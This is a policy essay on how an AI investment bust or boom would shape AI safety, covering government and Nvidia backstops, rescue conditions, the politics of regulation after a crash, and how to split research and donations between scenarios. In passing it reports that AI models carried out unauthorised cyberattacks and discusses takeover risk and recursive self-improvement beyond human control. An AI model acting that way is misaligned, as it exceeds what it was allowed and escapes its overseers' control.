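Hidden government help can be expensive. In the 1980s, American regulators loosened accounting rules so that insolvent savings banks could stay open. Many of the banks then gambled on risky loans, and the clean-up eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

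A large overt rescue would need new legislation. Since 2010, the Federal Reserve has been able to make emergency loans only through programmes open to many borrowers, so it could not create one for OpenAI alone. Officials can give covert help much faster.

### From a finance chief's remark to a permitting law

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal backstop could help pay for AI chips. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major frontier labs, so if one failed, others would take its place.

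OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then denied that the company wanted guarantees for its data centres. *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* (MacCarthy, 2025) quotes him as saying, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." But in late October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. In Block's terms, guarantees would have been an overt bailout and the tax credit something close to a covert one, although OpenAI was not in distress when it asked for the credit.

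A year later the discussion had moved to public ownership. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that government stakes in AI would concentrate more power in Washington. She writes for a conservative magazine, but some on the left also oppose a rescue. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), two progressive campaigners urge Democrats not to bail out the industry. They argue that the Obama administration suffered for years because voters thought it had rescued bankers and abandoned everyone else.

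Meanwhile, regulators made it easier to borrow. On 29 July 2026, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed that some data centre bonds are not legally "asset-backed securities". According to Dechert's *SEC Staff Grants No-Action Relief*, this covers bonds whose issuer owns the data centre itself and pays investors from its operating income, instead of holding a pool of loans that other firms made.

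The SEC's decision frees these data-centre bonds from rules on credit risk and conflicts of interest that Congress passed after the 2008 crisis, according to *Latham Secures SEC Relief For Data Center Securitizations* (Corso, 2026). One rule generally requires the seller to keep 5% of the credit risk, or $50 million of a $1 billion sale, so that the seller loses money if the bonds default. *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (Trapanick and Carpenter, 2026) reports that sellers can also skip some disclosures.

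The SEC staff's letter is weaker than a formal exemption. The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention* notes that the letter gives only the staff's view and has "no legal force or effect". The letter also predates any bust, so it is better described as support for construction than as a rescue. But investors in bonds from these securitisations usually have no claim on the company behind the data centre, so they would bear the loss if rents collapsed. Sellers with none of their own money at risk would have had less reason to be careful.

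The permitting law combines help with new charges. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that the law cuts the time opponents have to sue over energy projects from five years to 150 days. That should help builders who are mainly held up by a power plant or transmission line, but not those who can't borrow.

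BAAJA also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the law's sponsors, estimates that the centres could contribute $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under the old policy (*What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, Edwards, 2026). Two academic critics, Cha and Kircher, told congressional staff that the bill would speed up construction but do little or nothing to lower household electricity bills (*BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, 2026).

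A bust would test whether the payment rules protect other customers. If a utility builds a $500 million line for a data centre that then goes bankrupt, other customers may have to pay whatever it still owed. MacCarthy recommends non-refundable connection fees, minimum charges and performance bonds, which a utility could cash if the data centre used less power than its owner had promised. Regulators who are still writing the new rules could include these protections now, while builders have money.

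### Nvidia's private backstop

The largest backstop so far comes from a company, Nvidia, which in July 2026 was discussing guarantees of about $250 billion for a campus in southern Ohio that OpenAI would rent. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders would rely on Nvidia's finances. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during trading after the talks were reported, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026).

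Nvidia then limited the plan to the first phase and to less than $120 billion. An analyst quoted in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) said the risk in the original plan had made investors very nervous. On 17 August NVIDIA (2026) announced the final deal, under which SB Energy will build and own the campus and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. Nvidia will guarantee up to $105 billion for data centres with 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, and has an option to support another 3.75 gigawatts.

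Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, sets out what happens if OpenAI fails to pay:

1. OpenAI misses its rent, or becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease.
2. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same rent. If it can't, it tries to sell the site.
3. Nvidia pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers.
4. OpenAI owes Nvidia the money that Nvidia has paid.

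Nvidia has not published the minimum values, but if a building's minimum were $20 billion and a new lease were worth $15 billion, Nvidia would pay the $5 billion difference. If overbuilding had reduced the new lease's value to $6 billion, Nvidia would pay $14 billion. Losses above the cap would fall on SB Energy and its lenders. The guarantee also covers part of the lease and power payments, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026).

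State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in the deal. OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia matters only after OpenAI has failed to pay its rent, when it is least likely to have the money. SB Energy would also need a new tenant just after one of the world's largest AI companies had defaulted, probably when few others wanted several gigawatts of capacity in rural Ohio.

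Nvidia's guarantee also would not cover missed rent in a bust in 2027, because its obligations start only when the leases do, from 2028. They end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

By 25 October Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees, which could cost it up to $118 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That maximum is about equal to its latest quarterly revenue. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* reports that Nvidia has also agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032.

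Nvidia can afford these backstops while chips sell well. In a bust, its sales would fall just as its partners asked for money, whereas a government can still borrow in a recession. Private backstops may therefore delay requests for public help and make them larger.

Before signing in Ohio, Nvidia negotiated to be the exclusive supplier of AI chips there, with limited exceptions. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The government could negotiate too, because part of the campus is on federal land. As a landlord, it could require security standards or inspections without offering a rescue.

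### Would a rescue make AI safer?

People who favour a rescue can argue that a bust would damage the wider economy. MacCarthy cites an estimate that AI capital expenditure reached 1.2% of American economic output in 2025, a larger share than telecoms investment before the crash of 2002. About half a million people lost their jobs in that crash. Companies also have trillions of dollars in commitments off their balance sheets, so an AI bust could hurt pension funds and insurers too.

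That is a reason to protect workers and the financial system, but not necessarily the owners of data centres, since chips can keep running after a default. If insurers were in danger, regulators could support them and let the neocloud's shareholders lose their money. Slok's point about patient lenders also suggests officials would have longer to decide than in 2008.

National security is a better reason to help a frontier lab. The government may rely on the lab for cyber defence, and emergency money could keep it from selling its model weights carelessly or releasing a dangerous model out of desperation. But a short loan that paid for security staff and an orderly sale would provide most of these benefits without keeping the company independent.

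Keeping chips under domestic control doesn't require a rescue either. The government could block a foreign takeover, enforce export licences or buy the chips.

The main economic objection to a rescue is moral hazard: people take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. For example, a company might consider a $10 billion data centre with an even chance of being worth $16 billion or $2 billion. Its average value is $9 billion, less than it costs, so the company should not build it. If the government guarantees $8 billion of debt, the owners put in only $2 billion. Ignoring interest, they end up with $8 billion if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, for an average of $4 billion. They will build, and taxpayers will lose $3 billion on average.

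Such guarantees would prolong an overbuild and keep compute growing when a bust would have slowed it, and they might keep another competitor in the race. Alignment researchers could therefore lose much of the time a slowdown would have given them. MacCarthy opposes a rescue partly because he thought in 2025 that larger language models were a dead end. AI capabilities have since improved too much for that argument to be convincing, but a rescue would create moral hazard even if the technology succeeds.

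Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest. A government with a 10% stake in a $900 billion lab would lose $9 billion on paper if its own regulator delayed a model and the shares fell 10%.

General Motors (GM) is a worrying example. The American government owned shares in the carmaker from 2009 to December 2013. Two months after the government sold its last shares, GM began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, which a compensation fund later linked to 124 deaths. The federal road safety agency had decided against a formal investigation in 2007, before the government owned any shares, and again in 2010, while it owned them. Ownership therefore can't explain the whole failure, but it did not make the agency more alert.

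### What past rescuers demanded

In October 2008 the Treasury persuaded nine large banks in a single afternoon to accept $125 billion. In return it received shares paying a 5% dividend and rights to buy more, and the banks accepted some limits on executives' pay. It did not require the banks to lend more or, at first, to report how they used the money. The panel that monitored the rescue for Congress estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion in 2008 for assets worth $176 billion.

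Taxpayers eventually made a profit on the government's investments in banks, but the conditions attached to them did not last. Congress tightened the pay limits in February 2009, and in June ten large banks repaid $68 billion, which freed them from those limits. A lab that agreed to audits in return for a loan could likewise end the audits by repaying it once investors came back.

The most lasting safety measure came from regulators. In spring 2009 they tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession and found that ten needed a combined $75 billion in extra capital. Investors could see that the tests had consequences. In 2010 Congress required regular testing, including for banks that had repaid their rescue money.

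The government bargained harder with the carmakers. President Bush lent GM and Chrysler $17.4 billion in December 2008, on condition that they produce recovery plans by February. President Obama's officials rejected both plans in March, made GM's chief executive resign and gave the companies a final 30 to 60 days. Both companies went through bankruptcy. The first loan had given officials time to hire specialists, and their threat to stop lending was credible.

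Chrysler's rescue included a technical target. Fiat, the Italian carmaker that took over its management, started with 20% of the shares and could earn another 15% in three equal steps. One step required a car for US production that could travel 40 miles on a gallon of fuel. Fiat received the shares for each step only after meeting its target, which gave it a strong reason to comply, and it had met all three by January 2012.

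In its 2025 deal with Intel, the US government gained a 9.9% stake in the chip maker but gave up some control. It received the stake in return for $8.9 billion in grants that it had awarded but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also gave up its rights to reclaim $2.2 billion of earlier grants or to share in profits from them.

Under the Intel deal, the government can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, without negotiating again, if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-making business. A similar clause in an AI rescue could give the government extra shares if a lab dropped its outside audits.

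### Terms for an AI rescue

| Condition | Who could meet it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits before release | Frontier labs | The lab repays early and stops the audits |
| Security standards for model weights | Labs and the data centres that hold their models | The company cuts security staff to save money |
| A register of chips and checks on customers | Neoclouds and their lenders | Owners sell chips before officials have counted them |
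| Compute for public research | Any owner of chips | The owner supplies only its oldest or least reliable chips |

The conditions of a rescue have to match what the company can do. A neocloud can't promise to test a model that its tenant trained, but it can report who the tenant is and where its chips go. Since neoclouds would probably fail first, chip registers and customer checks may be the first terms officials need.

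Reserving compute for public research could cost little in a bust. If a rescued company with 100,000 H100s gave researchers 5% of them for a year, they would get about 44 million chip-hours, worth $44 million at $1 an hour. The Anthropic study of automated alignment research used around 800 chip-hours to train its small models. Outside researchers would still need frontier models, so a lab should contribute access to its models as well as chips.

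A government arranging a rescue in a hurry is likely to settle for whatever terms it can write quickly, so it should draft them before a bust. The carmakers' rescue suggests starting with a short loan to pay for security and essential staff, then giving more money only after inspectors have counted the chips and tested the models. Under a similar European Union rule, member states can normally give a failing company rescue loans for no more than six months before they need a restructuring or liquidation plan, and the European Commission has to approve the aid.

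Conditions also need an enforcer that doesn't lose money by enforcing them. The Treasury could hold the shares while a separate agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the tests. Congress would have to give that agency legal powers that continued after the company repaid its loan. Otherwise, labs that never needed a rescue would face lighter duties than the one that did.

### Buying the chips instead

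A government could let a company fail and then buy its assets. MacCarthy supports a proposal by the Center for Public Enterprise, an American think tank, for public agencies to buy distressed energy infrastructure and use it to meet future demand. Power plants and grid connections suit this plan because they keep their value for decades. In November 2025, Altman said it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure, as long as the public received the benefits.

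Chips are a riskier purchase. If a public research agency bought 20,000 used H100s at $10,000 each, it would pay $200 million, plus about $28 million a year for electricity. Renting the same chips at $1 an hour each would cost $175 million a year. Leaving aside staff, buildings and repairs, the purchase would pay for itself in about 16 months if researchers kept every chip busy and rents stayed the same. Rents would probably keep falling as newer chips arrived, so an agency that needed compute for only a year should rent.

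An auction also causes less moral hazard than a bailout, because the sale price goes to the failed company's creditors and shareholders receive something only if the creditors are paid in full. To keep moral hazard low, the agency would have to bid what the chips were worth to researchers, not what the lenders needed to recover their loans.

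## How would a bust or a boom change the politics of AI regulation?

A bust would probably affect which AI rules pass more than whether any pass. Anger about lost savings and electricity bills would build support for rules on finance and data centres, but politicians would pass rules against catastrophic risks only if they still believed AI was advancing. In a boom, capable AI would alarm the public, but governments would hesitate to slow spending that supports the economy.

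### Two predictions about a bust

Leicht's essay *Bubble Politics* argues that a crash would hurt the credibility of experts who make the case for safety rules. Many of them won politicians' trust by correctly predicting that AI would improve faster than most people expected. After a crash, politicians could look back and decide that these experts had exaggerated, even if AI kept improving. Leicht expects that it would, because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of compute.

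Leicht also thinks neither side of American politics naturally supports rules against catastrophic risks, because the right dislikes regulation and the left doubts that AI is advancing so fast. A crash would give both sides another reason to dismiss the danger.

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a crash would be an opportunity to restrict AI, because labs short of money would struggle to fight off restrictions and journalists would turn against them. It argues for campaigning then rather than waiting for an AI disaster, since AI capable of causing a disaster might also be useful enough to keep its political and financial backing. But it accepts that many safety advocates would lose influence, because they took positions inside institutions on the assumption that AI would rapidly become useful for almost everything, which few people would believe after a crash.

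| After a bust | Leicht | *We're not prepared* |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' influence | Falls, along with government support for AI | Falls, which opens a window for restrictions |
| Safety experts' influence | Falls | Falls, especially inside institutions |
| Likely result | Populist crackdowns, with less attention to catastrophic risks | Lasting restrictions, if a broad coalition is ready |
| Advice to safety experts | Keep quiet until the debate recovers | Help to build the coalition before the crash |

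One commenter on the essay doubts that a crash would change much. The commenter expects that richer companies would buy the failed labs, people would keep using AI, and only investors would be outraged.

### Why falling shares are weak evidence about AI

Investors can invest in AI progress only indirectly, by buying shares in companies that make chips, run data centres or sell AI products. Leicht points out that some of these investments can succeed only if others fail. For example, if labs keep most of the revenue from AI, companies that build products on the labs' models will do badly, and their shares could collapse even as AI transforms the economy.

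Higher interest rates can also lower the value of AI companies. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion a year indefinitely. If they want a return of 8% a year, the company is worth $125 billion. If higher interest rates lead them to want 10%, it is worth $100 billion. Its value has fallen 20%, although nobody expects AI to be less capable.

Good news about AI can also lower share prices. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day in January 2025 after DeepSeek's R1 showed that a capable reasoning model could be cheap. Leicht calls the market's response an overreaction.

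Politicians may still treat a crash as proof that AI has stalled, because some experts have linked the two. MacCarthy did so in November 2025, and a month later Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) described language models as reaching a plateau. AI improved enormously over the following year, so both were wrong about capabilities, whatever happens to the investments.

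A fall in AI companies' sales would be better evidence than a fall in their share prices, particularly if customers left because new models were no better than old ones.

### The autumn of 2026

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Two days later the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months as data centre backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the fall to votes for limits on data centres. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report, adds that investors feared AI spending would not pay off. Because politics partly caused the fall, it is a poor test of how a fall changes politics.

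Two proposals by senators in November 2026 provide some evidence against a rapid loss of credibility. In a letter on 19 November, during the Nasdaq's worst week since 2020, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) told the two candidates for Senate majority leader that the winner should have a plan for AI regulation on day one. It suggested a special Senate committee and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people in control. Four days later one of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, proposed compulsory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, liability for developers and more oversight of the industry's finances (Giella, 2026).

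Neither senator took falling share prices to mean that AI was fading. In early December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) still gave rapid AI progress as the Democrats' reason to act, and noted that AI models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

The autumn gives little support to the idea that a crash creates an opportunity for regulation, because the pressure for rules began before the November falls. In mid-September McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate. AI companies' political spending had also disappointed its backers before the falls. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that a network of groups with donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on the midterms and achieved little.

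A bust could damage the case for safety. In September, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money. A bust would make this suspicion more convincing, since any lab that called for a pause would probably be short of cash.

President Trump blamed the 5 November fall in AI stocks on the election and did not change course. The next day he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026). The White House postponed a meeting of outside science advisers, who include the heads of Nvidia and Meta.

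Trump has repeatedly rejected compulsory AI rules, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. According to Hickenlooper's letter, the Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so at least 11 Republican senators would have to join them. The Democrats could instead add AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. They can also use their committees to make AI executives testify, which doesn't require the president's signature.

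AI kept improving throughout the autumn and no major lab failed, so Leicht's prediction has not been put to a hard test. Safety experts would find it much harder to keep politicians' attention if a severe bust coincided with a plateau in capabilities.

### What voters want

Polls show wide support for regulating AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But "guardrails" is vague, and respondents didn't have to give up anything to support them, so the result doesn't show how much growth or convenience people would sacrifice for safety.

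In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed (Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Kennedy (2026), in *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, found in September that opinion of data centres had worsened since January, though many people were unsure or knew little about them.

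On 3 November voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the approved measures. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. Communities that hold such votes are usually already in a dispute over data centres, so they may be more hostile to them than the rest of the country.

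Mollman also reports that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats. But Republicans were more supportive on average, and they did badly in the election for many reasons, including the cost of living and anger at the administration.

### Local limits as a brake on compute

Refusing a data centre a permit can slow the growth of compute even if AI safety played no part in the decision. Texas matters most because it has 27% of the data centre capacity planned in the United States, by Wells Fargo's estimate, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new approvals. Georgia's governor-elect has also called for a pause.

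Suppose American computing capacity is on course to triple in a year, from 100 units to 300. A moratorium stops all the capacity planned in Texas, but a third of it moves to other states without delay, so the country loses 18% of the 200 units it would have added and ends the year with 264. If growth then returns to its old rate, the country reaches 300 units about six weeks late.

The effects would be smaller at first, because projects that already have approval could continue. They would grow if the moratorium lasted longer or more states copied it. Companies might also build abroad, where American inspectors would have less access.

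The limits are poorly aimed at dangerous AI because voters have other concerns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists their main worries as water, electricity, land and noise. Several Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, including any that would only run customer-service chatbots. At 2 kilowatts a chip, a site just under that limit could hold about 12,500 Nvidia B200s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three and a half months. That run would reach the threshold in California's and New York's safety laws.

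AI companies can also win over some opponents without making AI any safer. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums softened if companies promised to pay for the electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. In October Trump suggested that companies could pay communities a "dividend", and the permitting law he signed in December is meant to make large data centres pay for their power.

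Local opposition is likely to be strongest during a boom, when companies are looking for new sites. In a bust, companies would abandon many projects themselves, leaving opponents with less to stop. But a new dispute could begin over unused power lines, because some utilities would probably try to charge all their customers for them. Ari Peskoe, an energy lawyer at Harvard, predicts this in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*.

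### Growth and fear in a boom

Politicians have a strong reason to protect AI spending because it supports economic growth. Deutsche Bank warned in September 2025 that the United States might already have been in recession without that spending, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. About 62% of Americans said they owned shares that year, so a rule that alarmed investors could hurt most voters' savings. After the midterms, Trump told Americans that the result had reduced their retirement accounts. If a bust followed soon after a new safety law, opponents would probably blame the law.

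A boom produces more capable models and gives more people a reason to worry about them. As of September 2026, that worry had not led to a federal safety law. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that, despite warnings of a threat to humanity, Congress's only plausible step before the election was a weak measure on electricity costs. AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But California and New York passed safety laws during the boom, so growth doesn't prevent regulation everywhere.

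### Laws after the dot-com and 2008 crashes

American law changed after both crashes, but Congress mainly regulated what people blamed for their losses. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, but more than two years of falling share prices were not enough on their own to produce the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed it in July 2002, a month after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. The act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and created a regulator for auditors.

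Rules on the technology itself made less progress. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a law on online privacy. By October 2001 the agency had a new chairman, who thought it was too soon for such a law, and Congress passed no general privacy law that decade. The crash was only one of the reasons. A new president had also taken office, and the September 11 attacks had changed the country's priorities.

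The 2008 crisis led to rules on mortgages and derivatives because those products had caused the losses. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Democrats controlled both the White House and Congress at the time, and they will not control both in 2027. Congress loosened the act for many mid-sized banks in 2018, when the economy was growing.

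An AI bust caused by debt would probably resemble the dot-com crash. Congress would look first at hidden lease commitments, circular financing and electricity bills. If the bust instead began when a serious AI accident frightened customers and investors, the aftermath could look more like that of the 2008 financial crisis, and Congress would have a direct reason to regulate the models.

A government rescue of AI companies would add to public anger. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that another bailout would probably increase polarisation and might produce "true populist movements". Chatham House expects struggling labs to seek more defence contracts, which could make the government less willing to restrict companies it depends on.

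Safety rules might still pass as part of a financial law. For example, a bill that made AI companies disclose their lease commitments could also make them report dangerous incidents. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that the main corporate governance rules in Sarbanes-Oxley were proposals their supporters had promoted for years. Supporters of AI safety rules would have a similar advantage if they had a detailed bill ready before a crash.

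## How should safety effort be split between the two scenarios?

Most safety effort should go to work that helps whether AI spending booms or falls short, and to work that would come too late if it were put off and AI advanced quickly. A smaller share should go to writing plans for a bust, which takes little effort now. Projects that need five years or more deserve some support too, but the right amount depends heavily on when very capable AI arrives.

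### The break-even probability

To choose between projects, a research group needs to know how likely each scenario is and how much one more unit of work would reduce risk in it. Suppose a unit of work aimed at the fast scenario, a spending overshoot, cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A unit aimed at the slow scenario, a shortfall or bust, cuts it by three, because researchers have time to build on it. Work aimed at the wrong scenario achieves nothing. If p is the probability of the slow scenario, slow-scenario work is better when:

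3 × p > 1 × (1 − p), which gives p > 25%

A spending shortfall leads to the slow scenario only if it delays dangerous AI. If there is a 60% chance of a shortfall, and a 40% chance that it takes effect before dangerous capabilities arrive, the probability of the slow scenario (p) is 24%. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast can therefore expect a shortfall and still be right to prepare for fast progress.

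The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Fast-scenario work | Slow-scenario work | Slow-scenario work is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 point | 3 points | 25% |
| Other people do four times as much work in the slow scenario | 1 | 0.75 | 57% |
| A bust halves other people's work | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| The work has a 60% chance of maturing in time | 1 | 1.8 | 36% |

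The two rows about other people's work use a rule from Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so an extra researcher is worth a tenth as much in a field ten times as large. A mild shortfall could leave the safety field growing for years, which would make each extra researcher less valuable. A bust could shrink the field, which would make each extra researcher more valuable.

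By the same rule, a funder large enough to shape the whole field should not put everything into one scenario. If the field now divides its effort equally and the starting example holds, the best split gives half to each scenario when p = 25%, and two-thirds to the slow scenario when p = 40%.

Work that is useful in both scenarios can be a better choice than specialised work, even if it is less effective in each scenario than the work specialised for it. A project that cuts risk by 0.8 points in the fast scenario and 2 points in the slow one is the best choice whenever p is between 9% and 44%, and few people can estimate p more precisely than that.

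### Short timelines or long ones?

People in AI safety have argued about this choice for years, usually in terms of timelines, or how long it will be until AI transforms the world. Those who favour planning for short timelines point out that if that happens soon, only people already working on the problem can help.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, but that present work would be 1.5 times as well targeted at it and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on later arrival.

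He then tried a model in which work today attracts more work tomorrow, and found that work on later arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work on earlier arrival. The individual estimates varied enough to reverse either result. Everything forecasters now call a short timeline also falls inside his "soon" period, so his method is more useful today than his numbers.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that people will have time to change plans if progress turns out slower than they prepared for, but may not if it turns out faster. He tentatively favours planning for the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. He also lists reasons to plan for slower progress. Many safety researchers are young and will have more influence later, and some work, such as building a movement or negotiating certain treaties, has to go through many stages in order.

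Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is better. Its two authors estimate that a future without a takeover would be about 30–50% more valuable if AI fully automates its own research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition could let a few people seize power. A researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should therefore focus on the 2027 timeline only if the same effort would cut the risk there by more than about 1.5 points.

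The authors think experienced researchers can often meet that condition, so they recommend that these researchers focus on the shorter end of a two- to ten-year range. Funders should focus on the longer end, because new projects take time to absorb large sums. The authors admit they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, so their percentages aren't reliable enough to settle a close decision.

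Toby Ord makes the strongest case for slow projects in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Writing a book and waiting for it to have influence takes about five years. Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

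These figures depend on Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038, although he told Wiblin in a later interview that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. On the AI Futures Project's much earlier forecast, a book started now that takes five years would keep at most 35–65% of its value.

Slow research may lose less value than a book if timelines are short. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that an unfinished research agenda can still guide future AI systems that do research, which would otherwise rely more on their own judgment. AI models have so far been poor at designing evaluations, so a clear agenda written by people could be valuable even if those people never finish the research.

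### Should donors wait?

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss saving most charitable money until AI is rapidly improving itself. Investments might grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and charities could hire AI workers without the delays of recruiting people. They say the case for saving is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that the case fails if charities need years of experience to learn to spend well.

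*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors spend about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and recommends 30–50% instead. Many future donors already hold AI shares, so if one donor's investments grow tenfold, so will everyone else's, and the donor's share of total funding will shrink. *we need unhobbled donors* adds that new organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and labs.

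Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* describes a charity that expects $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or half each year. The second $100,000 would increase this year's funding by 9% if given now, but next year's by only 1% if given then.

A bust would change that calculation. If it cut next year's funding from $10 million to $2 million, $100,000 held back in cash would add 5%. If the donor had instead held AI shares that fell 80%, the remaining $20,000 would add only 1%. Saving in AI shares is therefore a bet on a boom, when safety groups will probably have plenty of other donors. A donor who wants to help after a bust should give some money early and keep a reserve outside AI shares.

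### What to do now, and what to prepare

| Action | When it is worth doing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Register large clusters and their chips | Any scenario | Inspectors have to find new sites in a boom and resold chips in a bust |
| Protect model weights from theft | Any scenario | Nobody can take back a stolen model, however much labs are spending |
| Let regulators lower compute thresholds as well as raise them | Any scenario | Bigger training runs drive progress in a boom, better methods in a slowdown |
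| Measure how much safety research reduces risk | Any scenario | The value of extra time depends on it |
| Draft rescue conditions | Prepare now, use after a bust | Officials can demand most when a company needs money, but have little time to write terms |
| Plan public purchases of data centres | Prepare now, use after a bust | Sellers accept low prices only when they are in trouble |
| Set aside cash to hire laid-off researchers | Prepare now, use after a bust | Many would refuse the salary in a boom |
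| Rapidly expand teams that test models before release | Urgent only in an overshoot | New models could arrive faster than existing teams can test them |
| Settle a design for usage meters inside chips | Urgent only in an overshoot | Chips sold without meters stay in use for years, and a boom would sell many more |
| Negotiate a pause with rival countries | Urgent only in an overshoot | Fast compute growth shortens the time for which a pause can hold |

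The actions in the last group are also useful in a slowdown, but governments and labs could then take longer over them.

Better measurement of how productive safety research is could let a regulator limit risk with less loss to customers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models a regulator that promises to cap monthly risk and limit delay to a year. If the regulator can't rule out that safety research is much less productive than in Gan's main scenario, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years under one policy that keeps both promises. If the regulator knew that the main scenario's productivity figure was right, the smallest loss under a policy of this type would be 4.1%.

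*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) proposes that Congress authorise the federally funded laboratories that already run public supercomputers to buy failed companies' data centres. Researchers could then use the sites through the National AI Research Resource, an existing pilot programme. Ramzanali warns public bidders not to push up the price, so a plan should include a spending limit. He also expects companies to cut research that benefits the public but earns no profit. Governments could fund that research instead.

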